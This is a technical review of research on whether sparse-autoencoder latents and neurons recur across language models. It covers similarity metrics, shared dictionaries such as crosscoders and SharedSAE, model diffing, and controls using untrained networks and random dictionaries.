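Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first reduces X and Y to their main directions of variation to remove noise. It then finds a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible over the n pairs. Each weighted sum gives every latent one number, its position along a direction in that model's space. The correlation is high if, for example, one direction in the first model separates latents for calendar words from the rest and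 a direction in the second model does the same for their partners. SVCCA repeats this with further weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is the average of the top correlations. Rotating either model's space changes the weights but not the score.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses distances. For each dictionary, compute the distance between every two of the n latents:

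Dᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

The score is then the rank correlation between the distances in the first dictionary and the corresponding distances in the second. It is 1 if the closest pair of latents in one dictionary is also the closest pair in the other, the next closest pair is also the same, and so on. Rotation leaves distances unchanged, so it doesn't affect this score either.

As a baseline, Lan and colleagues shuffle the pairs at random and compute both scores again. These are some of their results:

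| Models | Layers | Pairs kept | SVCCA | SVCCA, shuffled | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 11 and 21 | Typically 10–30% | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.195 |
| Gemma 1 2B and its Instruct version | 12 and 12 | About 50% | 0.84 | 0.008 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B | 25 and 25 | 7% | 0.3 | | |

The shuffled RSA scores for the two Gemma comparisons were about 0.0004. In the Pythia and Gemma models, the middle layers scored highest, and nearly every pair of layers scored significantly above chance except those that included the first layer. The pairing therefore carries information about how the latents are arranged.

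RSA scores were much lower than SVCCA scores throughout. One likely reason is that most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Nearly perpendicular unit vectors are all about 1.41 apart, so the ranking of most distances depends on tiny differences, and only the minority of closely related latents can add much to the agreement between models.

Lan and colleagues also compared small groups of latents that respond to related words. They listed keywords for each concept, such as "rage" and "smile" for emotions, and kept the latent pairs whose top tokens included a keyword. The p-value is the share of 1,000 random shuffles within the group that scored at least as high as the true pairing.

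| Concept group | Models | Pairs | SVCCA | Shuffled | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Pythia-70M and 160M | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | Below 0.01 |
| Calendar | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 | Below 0.01 |
| Emotions | Pythia-70M and 160M | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | Below 0.01 |
| Emotions | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 | Below 0.01 |
| Countries | Pythia-70M and 160M | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | Below 0.01 |
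| Countries | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The countries group failed the test in Gemma. This is weak evidence that the two models arrange countries differently, because the group had only 21 pairs and its score was still more than twice the shuffled average. Small groups score higher by chance, so the 0.83 for emotions and the 0.65 for calendar words are not directly comparable.

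The groups are also less about concepts than their names suggest. In the smaller Pythia model, "free" and "pain" appeared for the most latents in the emotions group, four each, and the keyword list also includes "kind". Since each pair must share a top token, many of these latents may represent particular words. The result would then mainly show that both models place related words near each other, which is believable but not very surprising.

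### Why a high score is not a high share

An SVCCA score of 0.70 describes the arrangement of only the pairs left after filtering, which excluded most latents, so it doesn't mean that 70% of latents recur. The SAEs for layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M each had 32,768 latents. The token filters left 8,170 pairs, and removing pairs with shared partners left 4,796, or 15% of the latents. Across the Pythia pair and the pair of 2B Gemma models, the share kept ranged from about 6% to 28%, depending on the layers.

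Two dictionaries of 10,000 latents could share only 500, arranged almost identically, and have an SVCCA score of 0.9. Two other dictionaries could share 6,000 latents in a looser arrangement and score 0.5. The second pair would have the lower score even though twelve times as many latents recur in it. Lan and colleagues say that they expect only some subspaces to match and that many latents have no counterpart, but someone who sees only the headline scores could easily miss this.

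The share of pairs kept is not a recurrence rate either. It is too generous because a correlation of 0.1 is enough to keep a pair. It is also too strict, because the filter removes punctuation latents, which are among those that Wang and colleagues found to match almost perfectly between Pythia and Mamba, and because the rule against shared partners penalises feature splitting.

Filtering also changes the scores. Lan and colleagues compared two SAE seeds on a small one-layer model trained on children's stories. Removing pairs that responded to full stops and padding raised the SVCCA score from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing pairs for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. For one pair of layers in the Pythia models, removing shared partners raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35. They also found that a set of pairs can have a fairly high average activation correlation, around 0.6, and still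 score only 0.03, so good individual matches evidently don't guarantee a similar overall arrangement.

Rare latents are hard to pair reliably because the text samples were small. The Pythia comparisons used 30,000 tokens, most of the Gemma comparisons 22,500, and the Llama comparisons 10,000. A latent that is active on one token in 10,000 would be active about twice in a 22,500-token Gemma sample. If two unrelated latents are each active only once, on the same token, their correlation is 1. Lan and colleagues got similar scores when they repeated the Pythia comparison with 90,000 tokens and with a different collection of text. That is reassuring about the average pair, but 90,000 tokens is less than a tenth of what Wang and colleagues used.

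The models in each comparison share a developer as well as a tokenizer, and some are derived directly from others. Even for Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version, which are nearly the same model, only about half of the pairs remained. That is the closest thing to a ceiling in the main results, and the usual 10–30% looks less low against it than against 100%.

A proper ceiling would require retraining the same SAEs with a second seed. Lan and colleagues did train their own SAEs on Pythia-70M with different seeds, but on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the SAEs in their main Pythia comparison. Only about 2–4% of pairs survived the filters in the experiments with the 100-million-token SAEs. The average SVCCA score between seeds was 0.376 at matching layers, whereas an SAE compared with itself scores about 1. Two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds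 can therefore score lower than better-trained SAEs from two different models, so some of the variation in the cross-model scores must come from SAE quality.

### When neurons hide shared features

In the comparisons so far, latents match across models better than neurons do. If superposition is the reason, decomposing two networks with SAEs should reveal similarities that comparing their neurons misses. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) tested this on networks trained from different seeds.

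They score two sets of units by soft matching, which uses optimal transport with the same mass on every unit. Suvorikova and colleagues note that this is a special case of their own energy-weighted method. When both sets are the same size, soft matching finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average correlation. Suppose one network has a neuron for each feature and each neuron of the other mixes n independent features equally. The best possible correlation between a pair is then 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features, even though both networks represent the same things. If a decomposition recovered the features exactly from each network, the score would be 1.

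To see how close real SAEs come, Longon and colleagues trained toy models on 64 known features, each present 10% of the time. The models had 8, 16 or 32 neurons, with two seeds for each size. The two seeds spread their shared features over the neurons differently, and almost no neuron had a counterpart with a correlation as high as 0.5. Replacing the neurons with SAE latents raised the soft-matching score considerably for the models with 16 or 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8. The 8-neuron models had room for only some of the features, and the two seeds kept different ones, so there was less shared structure to uncover.

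The researchers then trained pairs of ResNet50 and ViT-B/16 image classifiers from different seeds. SAE latents matched better than neurons in the deep layers of both architectures and in an intermediate layer of the ViT, but worse in an intermediate layer of ResNet50. Longon and colleagues suspect that features in that layer are simple enough to have dedicated neurons, so the SAE adds errors without removing much superposition.

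Longon and colleagues also used regression to predict one network's activity from weighted sums of the other's, rather than pairing units. Predicting neurons from SAE latents generally worked better than predicting neurons from neurons. But predicting one network's latents from the other's usually worked worse, which they attribute to the combined errors of two imperfect SAEs. Such errors are also why a within-model ceiling is necessary. They apply this kind of correction when they predict human brain responses to images, dividing the score by a "noise ceiling" that reflects how consistent the brain recordings are.

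*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) extends the regression test to a range of pretrained networks. In most comparisons, one network's latents predicted another network's activations better than the first network's raw activations did. The paper concludes that each network arranges features across its neurons in its own way, and that SAEs partly undo this. The result fits that explanation, but an SAE also gives the regression many more inputs, which alone could improve predictions. Longon and colleagues included SAEs with random weights to control for this kind of effect.

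None of these experiments establishes what share of their features two networks have in common, but they show that a low match rate between neurons can underestimate that share, as the GPT-2 results suggested.

### Claims about overall geometry

Huh et al. (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a broader claim about similarity between models. In Lan and colleagues' summary, it holds that the representations of vision and language models become more alike as the models grow and training methods improve. How far they converge is disputed. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) cites a critique by Koepke et al. (2026) and treats the hypothesis as background rather than as a premise of its own work.

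The hypothesis concerns the overall geometry of representations, so it doesn't predict what share of latents will match. Two models could place all texts at the same relative distances from each other, and their SAEs could still divide a shared subspace along different directions and produce few matching latents. Models that converge only weakly could also have many matching latents. If two models shared 5,000 features and each also had thousands of its own, the unshared features could make their overall geometries look quite different.

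## Training one dictionary for several models

When researchers match latents from separately trained dictionaries, some mismatches come from the SAE seeds rather than the language models. They can avoid this by training a single set of latents on several models at once. Latent 500 is then the same unit in every model by construction, so they don't need to search for its counterpart. Researchers still have to check how well the shared latents describe each model and whether they are active on the same tokens in all of them.

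### Crosscoders, Universal SAEs and SPARC

A crosscoder takes two models' activation vectors for the same piece of text, x₁ and x₂, and computes a single activation for each latent:

z = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + b)

Each model has its own decoder, so latent i has one activation zᵢ but two decoder directions, d₁ᵢ and d₂ᵢ. The loss adds both reconstruction errors to a sparsity penalty:

‖x₁ − x̂₁‖² + ‖x₂ − x̂₂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(‖d₁ᵢ‖ + ‖d₂ᵢ‖)

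A latent that helps with only one model can have a direction of almost zero length in the other. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, partly to follow features through the layers of a single model. They note that grouping the latents of separate SAEs by their activations could in theory do something similar, but that the randomness of SAE training makes this difficult.

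Because z depends on both models, a crosscoder doesn't reveal which latents either model would activate alone. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) gave each of three image models its own encoder. At each training step, one randomly chosen model's encoder turned that model's activations into latents, and all three decoders used those latents to reconstruct their own models' activations.

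*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) also uses one encoder per model, but all the models share one selection of latents. The method adds up each latent's activations across the encoders and keeps the k latents with the largest totals. An extra loss term, cross-reconstruction, trains each decoder to reconstruct its model's activations from the other models' latents as well as from its own model's latents.

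### How SharedSAE works

In September 2026, Ognev and colleagues applied a similar design, SharedSAE, to four language models from different developers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They recorded each model's residual stream about 85% of the way through the network. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active at a time. Training works like this:

1. Align the tokens. One model may have a single token for "1989" where another has "198" and "9". Go through the text in all four tokenizations at once and, where they differ, keep extending the shortest piece until all four pieces contain the same text. Take each model's activation vector at the last token of its piece.
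2. Encode. Each model's own encoder turns its vector into a list aₘ of 32,768 nonnegative activations.
3. Add the normalised votes. Divide each list by its length and add the results, v = Σ aₘ/‖aₘ‖.
4. Select jointly. Keep the 128 latents with the largest entries in v. Every model uses these same latents, but with its own activations.
5. Reconstruct. Each decoder rebuilds its own model's vector from that model's latents. It also rebuilds the vector from each other model's latents, after rescaling their activations to the right overall size.
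6. Sometimes let one model select alone. Half the time, replace v with the list of one randomly chosen model, so that this model determines the 128 latents for all four.

The loss is the average error of the models' own reconstructions, plus the average error of the cross-reconstructions, plus a small term that revives inactive latents.

The alignment procedure extends the two-model version in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026). Most pieces need little alignment, since 93% are a single token in all four models. The few failures were mostly in scripts such as Khmer, where some tokenizers split text in the middle of a character.

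The normalisation in step 3 matters because the typical length of an activation vector differs by a factor of about a thousand across the four models. Suppose one model's activations for three latents are 800, 600 and 0, and another's are 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If they are added directly, the first latent ranks highest, although it is inactive in the second model. After normalisation the totals are 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8, so the latent that is active in both models ranks highest. When Ognev and colleagues left out the normalisation, Gemma alone accounted for 93% of the vote.

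### Results on four models

The table compares SharedSAE with four separate SAEs and with the two earlier designs, which Ognev and colleagues retrained on the same language models. In the "alone" columns, each model selects its own 128 latents. Each latent's score is its median correlation over the pairs of models, and the correlation in the table is the median of these scores.

| Method | Explained variance, joint | Explained variance, alone | Correlation, joint | Correlation, alone |
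|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | | 83.1% | | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE | 79.9% | 80.3% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Universal SAE | | 76.0% | | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 73.2% | 61.3% | 0.94 | 0.00 |

SharedSAE's 80.3% is 96.6% of what the separate SAEs explain. Sharing reduces labeling work more than it reduces the number of parameters, because a researcher has one set of latents to describe instead of four, but each latent still needs separate encoder and decoder directions for each model.

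When each model selects alone, the correlation is about 1.8 times as high as for separate SAEs matched afterwards. The comparison favors the separate SAEs in one way, because several latents can have the same best match. Even so, 0.43 is low compared with the average of 0.74 that Wang and colleagues got for separate SAEs on Pythia and Mamba, although those models shared a tokenizer and training text and the search covered every layer. Ognev and colleagues also trained on only 3.9 million text positions, repeated many times, and SAEs trained on little data tend to agree less. The factor of 1.8 may not hold for other models or better-trained SAEs.

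Two SAEs trained on Qwen3 with different seeds had a median best-match correlation of 0.77, slightly below the 0.79 that SharedSAE achieves between different models. Agreement between models can exceed agreement within one model here because joint training removes the variation between SAE seeds and rewards agreement between the models. The 0.79 therefore isn't an estimate of how much the four models have in common.

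Most latents in regular use serve all four models. On 100,000 held-out text positions, with each model selecting alone, Ognev and colleagues counted the latents that each model selected at least 0.1% of the time:

| Models that select the latent regularly | Latents |
|---|---|
| All four | 10,776 |
| Two or three | 1,650 |
| One | 1,144 |
| None | 19,190 |

The 10,776 latents that all four models use regularly are 79% of those that at least one model uses regularly, and 33% of the whole dictionary. Regular use by all four is a weak form of agreement, because two models can use a latent equally often on different words. At a given position, all four models selected the same 59 of their 128 latents on average, compared with about 3 by chance. Reconstructions from these shared latents alone explained 72.5% of the variance, close to the 74.6% from an equal number of each model's strongest latents.

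The shared latents also tend to have the same meaning across models. Ognev and colleagues labelled 90 of them for each model without seeing the other models' labels, and assigned 88 the same concept in all four. They had picked mostly latents with broad use and high correlations, so the meaning of a typical latent probably matches less often. The latents' effects on the output were less similar. When the researchers added a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream and listed the 30 tokens it promoted most, the lists for two models typically overlapped by 19%, compared with zero for mismatched latents.

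### How much agreement the training imposes

Joint selection makes the same latents active in every model, which raises the correlations regardless of what the models represent. SPARC has the highest joint correlation in the table, but its median correlation falls to zero when each model selects its own latents. That zero overstates the disagreement, because the models still selected 49 of 128 latents in common at a typical position. Gemma used only 7,719 latents when it selected alone, while OLMo used 31,097. The models agreed well on the latents in Gemma's smaller set but not at all on the many rare latents outside it. Joint selection had hidden this disagreement because it almost never chose those rare latents. SPARC had also trained for only 8 passes over the data in the correlation test, far fewer than SharedSAE.

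The "alone" columns are therefore better evidence, but SharedSAE's training also imposes some of the agreement they show. In step 6, one model selects the latents from which all the others must reconstruct their activations, so each encoder learns to select latents that suit the other models. Leaving this step out of an earlier version of the experiment reduced the variance that Gemma explained alone from 73% to 16%.

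Ognev and colleagues also removed the cross-reconstruction loss in that earlier version:

| | With the loss | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, relative to separate SAEs | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| Variance explained from another model's latents | 60% | 4% |
| Median correlation | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Strongest 50 positions shared by all four models | 20 | 10 |

The first row is the important one because it shows that the models reconstruct their own activations equally well with or without the loss, so reconstruction doesn't determine how far they agree. Many dictionaries fit about equally well, and the loss steers training towards one on which the models agree more. The loss accounts for about a fifth of the correlation and half of the overlap in strongest positions. The remaining agreement can't all count as natural, because the shared selection stayed in place when the loss was removed.

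### Adding a model to a frozen dictionary

Extending the dictionary to a model that had no part in training it is a harder test. Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on three of the four models, froze it, and then trained only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. The frozen models kept selecting latents for part of this training, and the new model selected them alone for the rest. They repeated this with each of the four models as the new one. They also added Qwen3.5-2B to the full dictionary. This model has a different architecture, in which three quarters of the blocks use linear attention, which takes less compute than standard attention.

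On average, the variance explained for the held-out models was 98% of what their own separate SAEs explained. Their latents had a correlation of 0.79 with those of the frozen models, the same as when all four were trained together.

The 98% is less demanding than it sounds. Freezing the dictionary fixes which latents the original models use and when, but the new model gets 32,768 fresh decoder directions and an encoder to match. The results for stricter conditions are more informative. Each percentage is relative to the new model's own separate SAE:

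| What the frozen models supply | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the new model selects alone | 98% | 97% |
| Which latents are active | 95% | 94% |
| Which latents are active, and how strongly | 80% | 88% |

In the last row, the new model contributes only a decoder. The latents are computed entirely from other models, yet they still explain most of what the new model's own SAE would. This is the study's best evidence that the models share something that joint training didn't create.

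A decoder's success is evidence about the latents as a group more than about each latent. If one model's activations are roughly a linear function of another's, a decoder could succeed even when few individual latents have the same role in both models. Linear similarity doesn't fully explain the success, though. In an earlier version of SharedSAE, the best linear map from one original model's raw activations to another's explained 61% of the variance on average, while the shared latents explained 73%.

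The correlation of 0.79 is for individual latents, but the new encoder was trained partly on the latents that the frozen models selected. When Qwen3.5's encoder was trained only on those selections, it explained just 35% of the variance when selecting latents by itself, compared with 78% after mixed training. A new model's encoder evidently has to be trained to select latents by itself.

### Aligning the models before training the SAE

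A month earlier, Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, had aligned the models' activations before training a dictionary. They trained linear adapters that map each model's activations into a shared 3,072-dimensional space and back, with small networks common to all the models between the two maps. The losses rewarded accurate reconstruction within and between models. A contrastive loss also pulled together different models' vectors for the same text and pushed apart vectors for different texts. They then trained one TopK SAE in the shared space on vectors from four models, without indicating which model each vector came from.

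Agreement between two models is measured by their overlap, which is the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in at least one. The overlap was between 0.59 and 0.61 for every pair, compared with about 0.001 by chance. Since each model has 32 active latents, an overlap of 0.6 means that two models share 24 of them. OLMo-2-7B, which was added after the adapters were complete and was not used to train the SAE, had an overlap of 0.60 to 0.61 with the others.

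These figures mostly measure how well the adapters work. An SAE will activate nearly the same latents for two nearly identical vectors, whatever it has learned, and the adapters are meant to make the vectors nearly identical. On held-out text, a vector's nearest neighbour among another model's 3,600 vectors came from the same text more than 99% of the time. The SAE had not been trained on OLMo's vectors, but OLMo's adapter had been trained on 100,000 text positions to match the average of the other four models' vectors.

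Kim and colleagues chose their models by testing whether a linear map could connect each of nine candidates to Llama-3.2-3B. Four passed, and the other five, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B, failed by a wide margin. The overlap of 0.6 was therefore measured on models already known to align. Failing this test doesn't prove that a model has different features, since the smaller Gemma-3-1B fitted SharedSAE well, although at a different depth.

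The shared dictionary was also somewhat less accurate. Replacing a model's activations with the shared SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.19 to 0.40 nats, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for an SAE trained on that model alone.

### A possible description and the one an SAE finds alone

If one dictionary fits several models, a common description of them is possible, but an SAE trained on any one of the models might not find it. Thasarathan and colleagues tested this by comparing their universal dictionary with a separate SAE for each image model. They paired the decoder directions one to one and found a cosine above 0.5 for 23% of the latents in SigLIP, 26% in DINOv2 and 38% in a standard vision transformer. Random directions gave no matches. The latents most often active in all three models at once were also the most likely to appear in the separate SAEs.

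Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that joint training finds latents that separate training may miss. That is plausible, but some of the missing 62–77% may be due to the change of SAE seed rather than to joint training.

### Latents that belong to one model

Crosscoders can also look for differences between models, a use known as model diffing. The usual measure is a latent's relative decoder norm:

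‖d₁ᵢ‖ / (‖d₁ᵢ‖ + ‖d₂ᵢ‖)

A value near 0.5 means a latent is shared, and a value near 0 or 1 means it is specific to one model. Crosscoder training favours shared latents, so counting the two kinds may not accurately give the share of features that recur.

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary 2025 note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, explains why a dictionary trained on several models favors shared features. Suppose that an active latent lowers the reconstruction error by 5 in each model it serves, with a sparsity penalty of 3 per model. The net benefit is then 2 for a latent specific to one model and 4 for a latent shared by two. If the dictionary is too small for all the features, the shared ones get latents first. A model-specific latent has to represent several features to be useful enough to include. In the Claude models they compared, such latents were active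 about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things.

The same pattern appeared in synthetic data with 700 features and a dictionary of 1,024 latents, but not with 450 features and 4,096 latents. Real dictionaries are probably much too small for their models, so the bias should be common in practice. The researchers reduced it by making about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents permanently shared and giving them a much lower sparsity penalty, so that they would capture what the models have in common. The model-specific latents then became less active and easier to interpret.

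SharedSAE's training also favors shared latents, since a latent that serves only one model doesn't help with cross-reconstruction. Its count of 1,144 latents used regularly by only one model therefore doesn't establish that unshared features are rare. Many of those latents weren't exclusive to one model. Ognev and colleagues examined the 66 that looked most specific and found that only 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, had almost no response in the other models.

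Crosscoders can also make shared latents look specific to one model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A standard crosscoder often misrepresented how far a latent was present in each version. Training with BatchTopK instead of the usual sparsity penalty greatly reduced this problem.

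Jiralerspong and Bricken countered the bias towards shared latents by reserving some latents for each model. In their comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, 5% of the 131,072 latents could reconstruct only Llama's activations, 5% could reconstruct only Qwen's, and the rest could reconstruct both. In synthetic data, every crosscoder design they tried learned features specific to one model later than shared ones. Reserving latents shortened this delay and recovered more of the specific features, but usually also led to more shared features being labelled as specific. The researchers chose the 5% themselves, so it doesn't estimate how much the models differ.

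The method does find real differences. One of Qwen's reserved latents concerned alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions, and one of Llama's concerned American exceptionalism. Adding either latent's direction to its own model's activations strongly changed the model's answers on that subject, but adding a translated version of the direction to the other model had almost no effect. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained this crosscoder from three seeds. The Communist Party latent appeared in all three runs and the American exceptionalism latent in two, so the reserved latents a run finds depend on the seed, as ordinary SAE latents do.

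Most of the reserved latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Even a clear difference in representation does not necessarily mean a difference in knowledge. Jiralerspong and Bricken found no direction in Llama that is a linear counterpart of Qwen's direction for the Party's positions, but Llama may well represent those positions in some other way.

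## Whether recurrence reflects the task, the text or the decomposition method

If two separately trained models contain the same unit, it is tempting to conclude that the task requires it. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. A unit in one model has a close counterpart in another.
2. The models started from different random weights, so they would not have arrived at the same unit by accident.
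3. Something that the two training runs had in common must have led both models to it.
4. What they had in common was the task of predicting the next token.
5. The unit therefore reflects what the task demands.

With a good chance baseline, the argument is fairly safe as far as the common cause. The weak step is naming the task as that cause, because the runs share a lot besides the task:

- The text. A word such as "papers" is rare and looks the same every time. Any network that gives it a consistent vector contains something for a latent to pick out, even if the network has learned nothing.
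- The architecture. The same layers and activation functions might favour the same units whatever the weights are.
- A shared starting point. Two SAEs that begin with the same random weights may stay similar because neither moves far.
- The SAE's preference for sparse directions. An SAE looks for directions that are rarely active, and two SAEs might agree because they have the same preference.
- The matching rule. A lenient cut-off, a search through many candidates or a filter can turn a weak resemblance into a match.

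Comparing neurons avoids two of these problems, because it doesn't use an SAE and the models have different seeds. Gurnee and colleagues' scrambled baseline also addresses much of the matching problem, so the main remaining problems are the text and the architecture.

The effects of the text and the task are hard to separate because a language model's task is to predict text. One test is to give the same text to an untrained network. If a pattern still appears, the task is not needed to explain it.

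### SAEs on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on five versions of each model, using 100 million tokens of web text:

| Version | Token vectors at the input | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
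| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random | Random |
| Step 0 | Original starting values | Original starting values |
| Control | New noise each time a token occurs | Learned |

The re-randomised weights have the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replace. In the control, the model is fully trained, but a word such as "papers" gets a different vector each time it appears, so it gives the model no consistent information about the text.

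For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation based on passages that activated the latent. It then used the explanation to judge whether the correct tokens were marked in other passages. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance, with two of its latents scoring 0.503 and 0.497. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, which may be why Anthropic's 2023 study of one-layer transformers found a difference in such scores between trained and random models.

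But the latents were different. One latent in a re-randomised model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another was active on "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders". These latents respond to a string of letters regardless of its meaning. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens, which is low if the latent responds to only one or a few. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random models. In the largest trained model, for example, two latents from the first layer had entropies of 0.01 and 0.05, and two from layer 24 had 0.74 and 0.45. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and were still easy to explain.

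A short calculation shows why random networks keep so much of the text's structure. Suppose that the input vectors are sums of sparse features, x = Dz + noise, where z holds the features' activations and D their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the activations z are the same. Real networks are not linear, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through small random MLPs. The outputs still looked sparse, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise, so the architecture may add some sparsity. They leave open which effect matters more in random transformers.

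The study measured how easy latents are to explain, not whether they recur, but the equation implies that two untrained networks with different weights W₁ and W₂ would carry the same z. If SAEs recovered z from both, their latents would match perfectly by activation, although neither network had learned anything. Both the task explanation and the text explanation therefore predict high activation correlations between models. This problem especially affects the near-perfect matches between Pythia and Mamba, because Wang and colleagues found that the matched latents typically responded to a single token.

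### Whether anything recurs without training

In Dravid and colleagues' two Pythia-160M models, 0.3% of neurons matched before training and 8.6% matched after it. The models processed the same text and had the same architecture in both comparisons, so neither factor can produce many matches on its own. The recurring neurons must come from something the models learn.

The models could still be learning quite simple things. The number of matches was highest after only 1,000 training steps, perhaps because models first learn basic statistics, such as which words are common and which often follow each other. A neuron that detects the word "an" may recur because detecting "an" helps prediction. Its recurrence would then reflect the task, but would be little evidence about whether anything more abstract recurs.

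For latents, the closest equivalent is Gerasimov and colleagues' test on an untrained GPT-2, where the stable share fell sharply. They call it a "dead-salmon" control, after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. Latents from the untrained model could still get high explanation scores, so comparing recurrence revealed a difference that those scores could miss.

The result is also evidence that the text alone does not explain recurrence, since the trained and untrained networks processed the same text. However, the experiment changed only the SAE's seed, so it does not show whether latents from two different untrained models would match by activation. Randomizing the weights removes the learned task, but it also changes how much activations vary in each direction. Two SAEs might learn similar latents from the real GPT-2 partly because both fit the directions with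 the most variation. A fairer comparison would also train SAEs on artificial vectors with the same variances and correlations as GPT-2's activations, but no sparse features.

Lan and colleagues instead compared SAEs trained on a normal Pythia-70M with SAEs trained on a copy that had random weights but kept the learned token vectors. The SAEs reconstructed the two models' activations about equally well, explaining 75% and 71% of the variance on average. After the usual filtering, only about 1% of latent pairs remained, and their decoder directions were arranged very differently in the two models, even at the same layer. Lan and colleagues conclude that the similarity they found between trained models reflects the models' computations and not merely the sparsity of text.

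This supports their conclusion less than it seems to. The experiment compares a trained model with a random one, whereas the text explanation is about what two random models would share. A low score against the random model is also weak evidence about the model, because their SAEs were unreliable. Even SAEs trained on the same trained Pythia-70M, but with different text collections, had almost no similarity at layers 2 and 4.

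In GPT-2, latents for word fragments were the least stable, while stable latents more often responded to phrases and grammatical constructions. If recurrence came mostly from the tokens themselves, latents for single words and fragments would recur most. Stable latents were also about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to have a perfect explanation score. Both findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that recurrence comes only from the text.

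Between Pythia and Mamba, simple latents matched best and complex themes matched less well, which is closer to what the text explanation predicts. The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a second SAE gives a feature the same direction within one model, while Wang and colleagues tested whether latents in two models are active on the same tokens, where a match is easiest for simple latents such as one that responds to commas.

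### Random dictionaries

Researchers can use untrained networks to test the model's contribution. They can test the SAE's contribution by keeping the trained model and preventing part of the SAE from learning. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze the decoder directions at random values, froze the encoder at random values, or let the decoder directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

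The table shows their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The probing score measures how accurately a single latent can identify a property of a text, such as its language, averaged over several tasks. The editing score measures whether swapping latents can change one fact about a word, such as the country that Paris is in, without changing others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
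|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder held near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explanation scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose decoder stayed near its initial values. Korznikov and colleagues say the restricted SAEs match the trained ones, which slightly overstates the similarity. Across their models and SAE types, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. But the gaps are small, so a good score can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful directions.

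Recurrence is a harder test for a random dictionary to pass. Korznikov and colleagues did not match latents across seeds, but the outcome is easy to estimate. Suppose two of the SAEs held near their starts have different seeds, and a latent in each has turned as far as it can towards the same feature. Each direction is then a mixture:

0.8 × its own starting direction + 0.6 × the shared direction

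Different random starting directions are almost perpendicular in a space with 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between the two latents is about 0.6², or 0.36. This is well below the usual cut-off of 0.7, although the SAEs would do nearly as well as trained ones on the benchmarks. A stable latent must have moved far from its random start to nearly the same place in nearly every run.

### SAEs that start from the same weights

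That reasoning works only if the SAEs start from different weights. If they start from the same weights, latents that barely change during training will match each other regardless of what the models have learned.

SAEs can become good at reconstruction before their decoder directions move much. Korznikov and colleagues found that a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end. Most decoder directions were still close to where they began, and even after 10% of training, their cosine similarities with the starting directions were concentrated near 0.8.

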